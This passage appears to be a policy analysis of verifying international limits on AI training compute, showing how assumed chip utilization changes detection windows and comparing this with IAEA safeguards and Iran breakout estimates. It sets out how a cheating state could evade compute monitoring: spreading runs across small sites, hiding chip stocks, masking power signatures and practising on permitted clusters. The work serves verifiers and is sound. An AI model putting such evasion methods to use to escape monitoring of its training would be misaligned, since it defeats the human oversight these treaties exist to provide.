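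*How to Catch a GPU* gives no utilization figure. It defines an "enforcement breaking point" as the training size, in FLOP or an equivalent measure, at which a policy stops working, but reports its detection results as site sizes. Converting between the two requires a run length and a utilization rate. Over a year, 10,000 H100s could train a model with 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at full utilization, or 1.2 × 10^26 at 40%.

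To reflect uncertainty, the paper rates each detection method at four site sizes, with and without active concealment. With concealment, a verifier can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The paper adds the caveats that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### Discounts that look like utilization

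Rahman's main question is whether a developer could get around a training limit by spreading a run over many small sites. The sites would have to communicate over ordinary internet connections, so the run would be less efficient than one in a single data center. Rahman's model multiplies the operations performed by an efficiency factor:

useful training = operations performed × η

The factor η is a product of several losses. Sites that exchange updates only occasionally work partly from outdated information, which reduces η by about 2–10%. Compressing the updates reduces it by about 1% by default. The largest loss, from 10% to 85%, comes from averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart. A further loss applies if the sites divide the model among them. In the paper's main scenarios, η is between 0.15 and 0.80.

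These discounts apply in addition to utilization, which users of Rahman's simulator set for each site. At 40% utilization, a run with η between 0.15 and 0.80 would do useful training at 6–32% of peak.

That 6–32% belongs in the duration formula as a discount on C, the computation that the model needs, rather than as a value of U to compare with measured MFU. The chips in such a run could be just as busy as in an ordinary one, but each operation would improve the model less. The discount matters only if the treaty is about a dangerous capability. If the law counts operations, a run breaks it once its operations reach the limit, however little the model has learned. Rahman nevertheless compares the discounted amount with legal limits, which makes the limits seem harder to break than they are.

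Rahman and Shavit use "conservative" in opposite senses because each makes assumptions that work against his own conclusion. Shavit argues that inspections can work, so his conservative assumption favors the cheater. Rahman argues that evasion is feasible, so he "conservatively" focuses on pre-training, the hardest stage for an evader. A verifier who used a conservative estimate from Rahman's paper as a planning value would therefore get a detection window that is too long.

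Rahman describes three assumptions as generous to the evader: it has enough good training data to avoid repeating any, it is willing to train for years, and its sites all finish each step at the same time. The last assumption ignores late or failed machines, so it is similar to assuming 100% availability. Other assumptions are harsh on the evader. Rahman generally assumes that performance gets worse beyond the scales researchers have tested, and also applies a penalty for training a small model on a lot of data. Rahman calls this penalty excessively pessimistic in moderate cases, since developers often train this way on purpose to make the model cheaper to use. Because the estimate combines generous and harsh assumptions, it is hard to say whether it represents a best case for the evader or for those trying to detect it.

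The simulator has optimistic, expected and conservative settings, but they cover only the loss of quality from compression. Switching among them leaves utilization and data supply unchanged and still assumes that sites never fail. For one of the largest scenarios, conservative values reduce the quality-adjusted result by 49% compared with the best guess, which affects the window about as much as halving utilization.

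The evidence behind the discounts is also limited for runs of this size. The experiments used to set the main factors had at most 16 copies of a model, and the paper extrapolates to up to 250 times that number. Rahman changed the simulator's default after a public run in 2026 lost much less quality to compression than it had assumed. He considers the general conclusion about feasibility robust but the exact values above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

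### A window without a FLOP count

Gan measures the window in months of AI progress instead of dividing a training size by a speed. In Gan's scenario, two countries freeze their AI capabilities when one is six months behind the other. The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up after a secret restart, minus the implementation delay. The catch-up time starts at 12 months, twice the original lag, because the follower has relied mostly on the leader's ideas and has less left to copy as it gets closer. The catch-up time shrinks as the follower's stock of chips grows.

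In Gan's model, a pause lasts only while both countries think monitoring is worth its price. Deterring a secret restart requires a rate of discoveries of at least 0.383 per month, divided by the window in months. In the baseline, neither country will pay for more than 0.056 discoveries per month, so the window has to be at least 6.9 months. That condition fails after month 18.9. The sensitivity table varies the cost of monitoring and the implementation delay together:

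| Cost of monitoring | Last workable month, no delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

At the baseline cost, each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement's life by about four months. The inputs are illustrative, so the dates are less useful than the comparison between them.

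Gan's equations have no term for utilization. Computing power is an index that starts at 1 and doubles every six months, so a constant utilization cancels out. Utilization would matter if the follower were more efficient than the calibration implies. Raising utilization from 40% to 100% would get 2.5 times as much work from the same chips, which equals 1.3 doublings, or 7.9 months of growth. The last workable month would then be about month 11 instead of month 18.9, roughly the same loss as a two-month delay would cause.

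The secret program also runs at the follower's normal speed, with no efficiency lost to hiding it. In this respect, the catch-up time is based on a favourable case for the cheater.

Gan's standard for monitoring is much looser than Shavit's. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter the follower, so an attempt would succeed 68% of the time. A 90% chance of detection, which is Shavit's standard, would require 0.19 discoveries per month, about 3.5 times as many as either country would pay for. A verifier who adopted the 6.9-month window without accounting for Gan's looser standard would greatly overestimate the protection it offers.

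### Typical utilization and hidden chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Epoch AI researchers, uses 40% utilization to estimate the size of the machines behind past training runs. It divides each model's training FLOP by the length of the run and then by 0.40. The study isn't modeling developers who try to evade a treaty, so it uses 40% as an average and applies it to every run without a range.

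Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 89 days to train, provides a rough check. Using the H100's 16-bit peak, the method implies about 12,500 chips, compared with the 16,384 that Meta used at full scale. Over the 89 days, the run averaged only about 30% of the peak of 16,384 chips, although Meta measured 38–43% utilization while the run was working. Interruptions and time on fewer chips probably explain much of the gap. Because the method divides by calendar time, its 40% has to cover both utilization (U) and availability (A). A run with 40% utilization and 90% availability would achieve only 36%.

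For the study's purpose, this hardly matters. Pilz and colleagues find that the largest company-owned AI supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. The ratio would be 7.5 at 30% utilization and 14 at 55%. Their growth rates don't change at all, because a constant factor moves every point by the same proportion. (The number format could matter more. They rate machines at the fastest of three formats, so for a 16-bit run on H100s the true ratio would be only half as large.)

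An error in assumed utilization changes the length of a detection window proportionally. Assuming 40% utilization when a cheater achieves 55% makes the window 38% too long.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concentrates on how many chips a cheater could hide. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which the group presents as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The group's supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing power a competent Chinese effort could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal. The 80% interval is 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power. This assumes that the United States also carries out its side competently, so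 it isn't a best case for either party.

The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 14. If the distribution is lognormal, the matching 90% interval extends a factor of 5.4 either way from its middle, compared with 1.35 for the utilization range of 30–55%. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million hidden chips. At 40% utilization, these would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 15 days or one day. Full utilization would shorten that to six days or ten hours, but inspections every few months would be useless in all four cases. (By 2029, a forbidden model might of course need much more than 10^26 FLOP, and the window would be longer in proportion.)

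### Common practice

| Work | Purpose | Utilization | Whose best case | How it shows uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Number of chips to inspect | 100% of 16-bit peak | The cheater's | Table of run sizes and chip stocks |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Limits on training and chips | 50% of 8-bit peak, for costs only | Neither; the limits are cautious | Single limits that the parties can revise |
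| Rahman | Feasibility of training across small sites | Set by the user, with a separate discount η | Mixed | Three settings for compression losses |
| Gan | How long a pause can last | None | The cheater's, since secrecy costs no speed | Grid of monitoring costs and delays |
| Pilz and colleagues | Size of the machines behind past runs | 40% | Neither | Single value |
| *How to Catch a GPU* | Size of site that a verifier can find | None | Neither | Four site sizes, with and without concealment |
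| AI Futures Project | Number of hidden chips | None; the interval covers chips only | Neither | 80% interval |

Only Shavit chose a utilization figure with a cheater in mind. The 40% and 50% figures come from estimates of ordinary training, where an error in either direction does little harm, so a verifier who copies one of them inadvertently assumes typical throughput.

Analysts leave utilization out at least as often, usually because they count H100-equivalents. Two analysts can then agree on a hidden stock and still calculate windows that differ by a factor of 2.5. They also define the unit differently. Rahman compares chips by their 16-bit speed, while Pilz and colleagues take each chip's speed in the lowest-precision format it supports and divide by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but has no faster 8-bit mode counts as one H100-equivalent by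 the first method and half of one by the second. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a site could have 16 of those chips by the first method or 32 by the second.

When these works give ranges, they do so for inputs such as run sizes, hidden chips, compression losses or monitoring costs, but never for utilization. This omission matters for legal limits at sites with a known number of chips, because utilization is the main uncertainty there.

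The table also has no figures in the middle of the range, such as the 55% of 16-bit peak that ByteDance reached on more than 12,000 chips. That result is the best evidence of what a skilled cheater could do in 16-bit training. At 55%, Shavit's inspectors would check 32 chips a year instead of 59 or 23, and the largest unmonitored cluster under MIRI's draft would take 3.6 years to reach the threshold for banned training, instead of two or five.

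## How nuclear safeguards handled the same choice

Nuclear inspectors have had to choose between best-case and typical assumptions for about half a century. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) says that most of states' efforts at ambitious verification for international security have been in nuclear arms control. Some of the arithmetic is also the same as for AI chips, since a state that secretly enriches uranium has a fixed amount of work to do and a fixed number of machines, which run well below their rated output.

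### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. To decide how often to visit, it starts from the "conversion time", which its current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the time a state would need to turn a material into the metal components of a bomb. It then derives a timeliness goal from the conversion time, which is the target time for detecting a diversion. The goals in the table come from the glossary's 2001 edition, and the current edition still ties the frequency of most routine inspections to such goals.

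| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that all the necessary facilities already exist, that the state has tested its processes (for example on dummy components), and that the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are finished. They also leave out transport and final assembly. The glossary's justification is that nobody can rule out that a state has these capabilities, whatever its circumstances.

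These assumptions favour the cheater, but they are plausible. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Someone has therefore already achieved the IAEA's best case, unlike 100% chip utilization.

The timeliness goals are looser than the conversion times. A state that diverts metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the components about three weeks before the next one. Cochran finds this puzzling, since the 2001 glossary says that detection time should roughly match conversion time. He also thinks a month is too short for diplomacy to stop a weapon, and he says that limited resources and resistance from member states kept actual inspections less frequent than the goals. An advisory group proposed the original values in 1977 as provisional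 guidelines. The IAEA thus calculates with a best case but schedules inspections according to what its resources allow.

Under the 2001 rules, the IAEA could also accept longer detection times in a state where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The conversion times stayed the same. A verifier of AI training could likewise inspect a trusted state less often without assuming that its chips are slower.

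None of this helps at a site that inspectors don't know about. Baker recounts that the older safeguards system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. States then strengthened the system considerably.

### Rated and observed centrifuges

For a state that has no weapon-grade uranium yet, analysts estimate a "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough for one bomb. They usually count 25 kilograms as enough. Centrifuges do the enriching, and analysts measure their output in separative work units (SWU), which play the same role as FLOP in the duration formula:

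breakout time = SWU needed / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

In September 2009, the United States revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges. US officials said the plant was the right size to make material for one or two bombs a year. Five days later, Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) calculated how long the plant would take to make enough material for its first bomb at different levels of output. It assumed that Iran would install the IR-1, its standard centrifuge, and that a bomb needed 16 kilograms of material.

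| Output per IR-1 | Basis | Years, from natural uranium | Years, from low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SWU a year | Observed at Iran's Natanz plant | 2 | 0.6 |
| 1 SWU a year | Twice the observed rate | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 SWU a year | Estimated capacity | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Iran Watch concluded that Iran would have to quadruple its centrifuges' output to match the US projection. The design allowed that in theory, but Iran didn't appear to have achieved it. (Starting from low-enriched uranium saves about three-quarters of the work, much as an open-weight model can give a cheater a head start on training.)

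Two research groups in Washington then disagreed more sharply over how long Fordow would need to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium. Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich, of the Federation of American Scientists, estimated four years. David Albright and Paul Brannan, of the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), said roughly one year.

In *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, Barzashka and Oelrich (2009) used an output of 0.44 SWU a year, based on almost a year of IAEA data on Natanz. They preferred the inspectors' calibrated measurements to Iran's own logbooks, which overstated production. They assumed that Fordow would perform as well as Natanz had recently, scaled by size, and acknowledged that this would be wrong if Iran's performance improved suddenly rather than gradually.

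Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article on the Fordow Enrichment Plant*, thought 1.0–1.5 SWU was reasonable for new machines. The theoretical maximum was 3, and Iran's stated goal was close to 1.5. They argued that the Natanz average included broken or idle machines. In *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow* (2009), they added that past performance would almost certainly understate a future plant's, because Iran had learned from running Natanz and would build and install its centrifuges better.

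Output per machine explains most of the gap between four years and one. Using Albright and Brannan's conversion, 3,000 machines at 0.44 SWU each would make about 9 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, or 25 kilograms in 2.8 years. Some of the remaining difference comes from how much usable uranium each side assumed the plant would leave in its waste.

Production at Iran's Natanz plant stayed level while the number of centrifuges in use fell by a fifth, which Albright and Brannan took as a sign that many had been idle. Barzashka and Oelrich replied that the calibrated data showed only a small rise in output per machine, from 0.43 to 0.49 SWU. Idle machines could matter much only if at least half of the centrifuges the IAEA counted as operating were doing nothing. Similar confusion can arise with chips if someone calculates utilization by dividing a run's output by the total number of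 chips in the building.

Arms Control Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (2009) collected ten estimates of the IR-1's output. The four that described nominal performance ranged from 2.0 to 2.2 SWU. The other six ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and averaged 0.97, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 1.83. Early estimates were near the rated output because analysts had little except the design to go by, and estimates then fell for years as data from Natanz arrived.

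Later figures fell between the two sides' estimates. The Critical Threats Project (2012), at the American Enterprise Institute, used 0.9 SWU as roughly what Iran had demonstrated by late 2011, and Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* gives about 0.8. Some of the apparent rise since 2009 may come from different ways of counting machines. But at 0.9, Iran would have needed about half the time expected by a verifier who had planned on 0.44, and more than twice the time expected by one who had planned on the nominal 2. Putting 0.9 into Iran Watch's formula gives 14 months for Fordow, compared with two years at the observed rate and six months at estimated capacity.

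By coincidence, 0.8–0.9 SWU is 40–45% of the nominal output, about the share of peak throughput that Meta got from its H100s. The more useful lesson is that observed performance was a poor guide to a program that was still improving, and a cheater's first large training cluster may improve in the same way.

### A realistic minimum

In 2011, analysts disagreed similarly about Natanz itself. Gregory Jones, of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, estimated that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb there in two months. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Debunking Gregory Jones Again*, estimated six months or more. Both assumed 20 kilograms per bomb.

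This time the main issue was how well the whole plant would work, rather than the rating of each machine. Jones assumed "ideal" cascades, linked groups of centrifuges that waste no separative work, even though Iran had set its cascades up to make reactor fuel. Albright and Walrond allowed for breakage and for how Iran's cascades actually performed. They said ISIS had used the simpler calculation in 2010, but only to find the minimum possible time, and had since switched to a more realistic model.

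In *Going Nowhere Fast*, Jones (2011) replied that his method was open, while ISIS hadn't published its newer calculations. He asked whether ISIS's six months was a best estimate or a worst case. The question was fair because ISIS had written "less than six months" in early 2010 but "at least six months" in 2011, even though Iran by then had more capacity and more enriched uranium. Without knowing which kind of estimate ISIS meant, readers couldn't tell whether the two sides disagreed about Iran or were answering different questions.

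In a later ISIS paper, *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard (2020) define a breakout estimate as a "realistic minimum time" or "credible worst-case estimate", not an average. Their calculator starts from ideal cascades and lengthens the result to match detailed simulations of Iran's plants. It includes normal breakage and inefficiency, but not all the delays that Iran's program had suffered. Albright and Burkhard warn against arbitrarily adding difficulties, because Iran could do better than expected as well as worse.

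That is close to best-case throughput in AI training. In the reference case, it would mean something like 55% utilization and 97% availability.

The Critical Threats Project made a worst-case assumption about Iran's intentions but not about its centrifuges' performance. Its "worst case" had Iran devote every operating centrifuge at Natanz to weapon-grade uranium, with each one performing only at the demonstrated 0.9 SWU.

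### The one-year target

The IAEA takes the conversion time as given and schedules inspections around it. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, instead aimed for a breakout time long enough to act in, and lengthened it by limiting Iran's centrifuges and uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, supporters presented the 12-month breakout time as a buffer that would let other countries respond, while critics complained that it was only 12 months.

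Before the deal took effect, Iran had over 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges deployed and 14 tons of low-enriched uranium. For those amounts, Albright and Burkhard's calculator gives a breakout time of 2.2 months. With 5,060 centrifuges operating and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, it gives 12.4 months.

The 12-month figure depended on the assumed output per machine. The Washington Institute reports that the US government used 0.9–1.0 SWU a year for the IR-1, while Iran used 0.66. If breakout time were inversely proportional to output, 12 months under the US assumption would be 16 to 18 months under Iran's, and about six months at the nominal 2 SWU. The institute also thought broken or disconnected machines might be making the IR-1's potential look lower than it was. Each government had an interest in its own figure, since a lower output per machine would justify letting Iran keep more machines.

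The assumed number of centrifuges mattered as much. Iran had put about 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m centrifuges into storage, and the 12.4-month estimate assumes that it would bring back only IR-1s. Albright and Burkhard find that the time falls to seven or eight months if Iran also reinstalled the IR-2ms. They consider that more likely, and note that when Iran later violated the deal, it reinstalled a group of IR-2ms early on.

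It was also uncertain when a breakout would be recognized as having begun. FPRI's *Seven Problems John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) notes that a cap on enriched uranium works only if Iran keeps shipping out or converting what it produces. Iran could begin a breakout while blaming technical trouble or transport delays, and would be well over the cap before anyone was sure what was happening. A cheater who keeps a permitted cluster running under some excuse could gain time in the same way.

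An AI treaty written like the 2015 deal would choose the window first and then limit the chips. To make the reference run take a full year, it would have to keep a cheater's hidden stock below about 8,900 H100s if they ran at 40% utilization and 90% availability, 6,000 at 55% and 97%, or 3,200 at full rated speed. Negotiators could count Iran's declared centrifuges, but the effectiveness of a limit on hidden chips depends on how well the verifier can find them.

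### What breakout time leaves out

Many analysts thought governments relied too much on breakout time. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, called it a "deceptively simple" criterion. Thielmann (2014), of the Arms Control Association, considered it necessary but not sufficient for setting a negotiating position.

The most obvious omission is weaponization. Albright and Burkhard accept that building a bomb from weapon-grade uranium could take substantial extra time, especially if Iran wanted a reliable missile warhead. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* also objects that most scenarios stop at material for a single weapon. Iran Watch expected a new nuclear power to want at least five. According to its table, 3,000 IR-1s would take ten years to produce enough uranium for five weapons at the output observed in 2009, and 2.6 years at estimated capacity.

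A breakout time also doesn't account for the cheater's own doubts. A government that starts a dash can't be sure that its machines will hold up or that its first weapon will work, and if other countries find out halfway, they may attack before it can deter them. It would probably plan on a slower schedule than the one its opponents fear, so the shortest time in which it could succeed is a poor guide to when it would try. By September 2022, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2022) put Iran's breakout time at zero. After Israel and the United States struck Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, Iran Watch still described a dash for an arsenal as a future possibility.

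Overestimating capacity can also mislead a verifier about what the other side is doing. Barzashka and Oelrich thought Fordow was too small for either a commercial or a military program, and inferred that it made most sense as one of several planned sites. If Fordow could have produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb in a year on its own, there would have been less reason to look for other sites. A verifier who finds a cluster of 5,000 chips faces a similar question, because the assumed utilization affects whether the cluster looks like a complete project or part of a larger one.

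Albright and Burkhard argue in their defence that uranium production is the stage outsiders have the best chance of seeing. Weapon work would most likely happen at secret sites and might have been going on for years, so other countries might not detect it until Iran tested a bomb. They also argue that a realistic worst case is a supportable way to express the risk when nobody can assign a probability to every possibility. Their defence answers the point about weaponization fairly well, since a verifier can't schedule a response around time it can't observe. It doesn't answer the point about intent, but a breakout time doesn't predict whether Iran would try.

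A cheater's caution may not lengthen the detection window. The IAEA's 2001 glossary assumes that a state plans its diversion to have a high chance of success and little risk of early discovery. Such a state would prepare and test as much as possible before taking any material. A cautious cheater in AI training could likewise practise on permitted runs first, which might shorten the prohibited training that the verifier has to detect.

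### Where the parallel holds and where it fails

The parallel is closest for a fixed, known stock of machines. For both centrifuges and chips, rated output gives a shorter detection window because it assumes a faster pace than anyone has achieved, while recent performance can give a window that is too long. Operators of either may also have a reason to look inefficient. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's warning that the IAEA couldn't verify the capacity an operator declared for a centrifuge plant, so the operator could understate it and make extra uranium between monthly visits. Similarly, a data center that reports 30% utilization but achieves 45% would leave a third of its work unaccounted for.

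Chips are easier to assess than centrifuges, though. Outsiders never had an operating IR-1 plant to experiment with, and even the IR-1's rating was uncertain. A table by Miller in Arms Control Wonk's *More Fun With SWU* (2006) rates the design the IR-1 came from at between 1 and 3 SWU. But Nvidia publishes the H100's peak speed, and a verifier can measure utilization on a test cluster.

Inspectors can also find traces of highly enriched uranium on surfaces inside a plant, and Miller considered this a significant deterrent to misusing declared sites. Computation leaves no such residue, so a scheme like Shavit's has to make the chips record evidence as they run.

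The nuclear and AI calculations differ most in how quickly the amount required changes. The amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and the designer's skill, and it changes little over time. Experts disagree about the right figure, and Cochran cites an earlier proposal to cut the IAEA's quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Even so, the quantities and conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 glossary are the same as in the 2001 edition. The computation needed for a given AI capability, by contrast, may fall by a factor of three in a single year, so Baker suggests that an AI treaty should update its thresholds as training becomes more efficient.

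A state that has made enough material for one bomb still has to build the weapon, and it must do more enrichment for a second. If inspectors are a month late, other countries may still have time to act before the state has a usable arsenal. An AI developer that cheats needs no second training run, because it can copy the finished model's weights. The critics' complaint that breakout time ignores weaponization and counts only one bomb therefore applies much less to AI. If a verifier overestimates the detection window for AI, other countries have no comparable extra time to act unless the dangerous capability needs a lot of further training.

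## Which value to plan on, and what each error costs

A verifier has to choose one detection window to plan on. If the window is too long, a forbidden run can finish before anyone stops it. If it is too short, the verifier inspects more often than necessary, demands more access to the other side's data centers and raises more false alarms, all of which may reduce support for the treaty.

### What each error does

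Suppose the verifier needs 30 days to respond, and detection comes at random after 60 days on average. "At random" means that the run is equally likely to come to light on any day, however long it has already lasted. Gan models monitoring in the same way. The chance of catching a run of T days in time is then

1 − e^(−(T − 30) / 60)

A run at full rated speed takes 58.5 days, and the verifier has a 38% chance of catching it in time. At the best published utilization (55%) and availability (97%), the run takes 110 days and the chance rises to 74%. In the reference case, the median run takes 164 days, and the chance of catching a run of that length is 89%.

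To restore the 89% chance of catching a run, the verifier has to detect the 110-day run after an average of 35.8 days and the 58.5-day run after an average of 12.8. A faster response alone would not be enough, because even a verifier that responded instantly would catch only 84% of the 110-day runs and 62% of the 58.5-day runs.

Each row of the table describes a monitoring system with an 89% chance of detecting the run it was planned for. The last three columns show how well that system detects runs of different lengths.

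| Planned window | Average time to detection | 58.5-day run | 110-day run | 164-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 days | 60 days | 38% | 74% | 89% |
| 110 days | 35.8 days | 55% | 89% | 98% |
| 58.5 days | 12.8 days | 89% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

If a verifier plans on 164 days and the cheater needs only 110, 26% of such runs escape instead of 11%. If the verifier plans on 58.5 days instead, only 0.2% escape, but the extra protection is expensive. If monitoring cost is proportional to the detection rate, as in Gan's model, planning on 110 days costs 1.7 times as much as planning on 164, and planning on 58.5 costs 4.7 times as much as planning on 164.

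The value of the extra monitoring depends on how likely a fast cheater is and how much damage a missed run would do. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone attempts a 110-day run, planning on 110 days instead of 164 lowers the chance of a missed run by about 0.8 percentage points. The verifier should then pay for the extra monitoring if it costs less than 0.8% of the loss from a missed run. This decision is easy if the forbidden model could cause a catastrophe, but harder if it would be only slightly better than permitted models.

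The 30 days for response may be too few. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the response to a violation starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, which often take months to have any effect. If the verifier reserves 60 days, the chance of stopping the 110-day run falls from 74% to 57%, and the verifier can't stop the 58.5-day run.

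When inspectors visit a known site at fixed intervals, they can count on catching a cheater in time only if the violation takes longer than the interval. Suppose they come every 120 days and never miss a violation. A cheater who starts the day after a visit and needs 164 days still has 45 days left when they return, so there is time to respond, but one who needs 110 days has already finished. Unannounced visits at random times avoid this problem because the cheater can't choose a safe starting date.

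False alarms increase with the number of checks. If a verifier checks 100 sites a month and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 12 false alarms a year. If it checks 4.7 times as often, it will get about 56. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring between rival states, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But if the verifier routinely dismisses anomalies as faults, a cheater can pass off violations as faults too.

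More inspections also reveal more secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that records of chip availability and breakdowns could show a rival how reliable a country's computing base is. A government worried about this will restrict access, which leaves the verifier less certain and more inclined to demand further inspections. States therefore have reason to withhold the data that would settle the argument about utilization and availability.

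### The case for best-case throughput

A missed training run may do permanent damage, because others can copy the finished model. Daley writes that detection after that point gives "information, not a warning". A false alarm at a declared site may mean only a few days of lost computing.

However, losing the treaty may also be irreversible. *An International Agreement* acknowledges that leaders may weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If excessive inspections lead a major power to withdraw, it can train on all its chips, not just 20,000 hidden ones. A missed run may matter less than the irreversibility argument implies. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader's frozen capability, but the leader still reaches the model's final milestone first after the pause.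 The argument is strongest when a single forbidden model could be decisive or catastrophic.

The cheater may also be a state that can hire the best engineers. Both records in the 110-day estimate come from one company, ByteDance, though from different runs on different chips. A government is more likely to start a secret run if it has a strong team, so the cheaters a verifier faces may be faster than the average developer.

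Good engineers still need time to tune a new cluster, so a secret team probably won't reach record speed on its first day. The delay would be shorter if the team could practise on a permitted cluster first. The verifier should therefore assume the cheater's team is good, unless practice clusters are scarce or closely monitored.

The last argument is that the published figures may be out of date, because leading companies disclose little about their training runs. But those figures don't show utilization rising. ByteDance's 55% from 2024 is still the highest published for a run on more than 10,000 chips. Faster number formats are a better reason to worry that the figures are out of date, but a verifier will notice the improvement if it keeps its estimates in FLOP per second and updates them regularly.

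These arguments support planning for a competent cheater who matches the best utilization achieved so far, but not for one who runs every chip at its full rated speed.

### The case for typical throughput

No cheater can reach 100% utilization, and a verifier that assumes one can would have to check 59 chips a year under Shavit's scheme, instead of the 23 needed at 40%. That is a good reason not to plan on the rated peak, but it doesn't justify planning on 40%, which real teams have exceeded. A very good team that switched to 8-bit training might finish the reference run in 72 days, at 97% availability.

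Combining several extreme assumptions also gives an improbable result. With the illustrative ranges for the reference case, only about 1 run in 50 would finish within 110 days. But those ranges describe developers in general, and a cheater isn't a random draw from them, because it chooses its own engineers, hardware and starting date.

The objection to stacking is stronger for C, the computation the forbidden model needs. A good team can use the most efficient known methods, but it can't decide how much computation the capability requires. A verifier can therefore reasonably set utilization and availability at their best demonstrated values while treating C as uncertain. For a legal threshold, stacking makes little difference, because the stacked window of 110 days is only nine days shorter than the 5th percentile.

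The best argument for planning on typical throughput is that a stricter standard can lead to no inspections at all. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgments about acceptable uncertainty rather than technical findings. The talks failed over this and other points, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

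AI agreements could fail in the same way. In Gan's example, no agreement is possible from the start if monitoring costs twice the baseline. *A system overview* predicts that states will accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. If a verifier needs 4.7 times as much monitoring to guard against an impossible 58.5-day run, the cost could easily exceed such a limit.

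Opponents of a treaty can also exploit extreme assumptions. During the test-ban debate, they emphasized that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley says the effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and other signs of the test. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban. Opponents of an AI treaty could do the same by assuming that a cheater's chips run at their rated speed.

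If governments can only afford monitoring that suits a 164-day run, a competent cheater will still finish in 110 days. Governments should know that their chance of catching it is then 74%, not the 89% they would have against the longer run. An AI verifier that has to compromise can calculate with a short window but schedule less frequent inspections, as the IAEA does, and publish both the window and the inspection interval.

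Negotiators can also look for cheaper ways to close the gap. In Gan's model, if two countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the agreement becomes more valuable to both, so they are willing to pay for more monitoring. This moves the last workable month from 18.9 to 25.5.

### Whether hiding slows a run down

Hiding a training run may not slow it down, though some of the case for typical throughput assumes it does. Splitting chips between buildings does slow training, and poor cooling or lack of the manufacturer's support can too. But a state can do much of the work of hiding a run before it starts. It might spend two years preparing an underground hall with good cooling and fast networks, and then train at the same speed as an ordinary developer.

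A cheater can also hide by using fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. With 5,000 chips instead of 20,000, each working as fast as before, the 110-day run takes about 440 days. Hiding does slow the run here, but that effect belongs in N, the number of chips. A verifier that has already set N at the largest stock that could stay hidden may count the same disadvantage twice if it also assumes low utilization because the site is secret.

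There is some direct evidence for sites whose power use the verifier can measure. In the small-scale training tests in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the strongest concealment method needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. If the same increase applied to the reference case, a 110-day run would take 212 days and a 164-day run would take 317.

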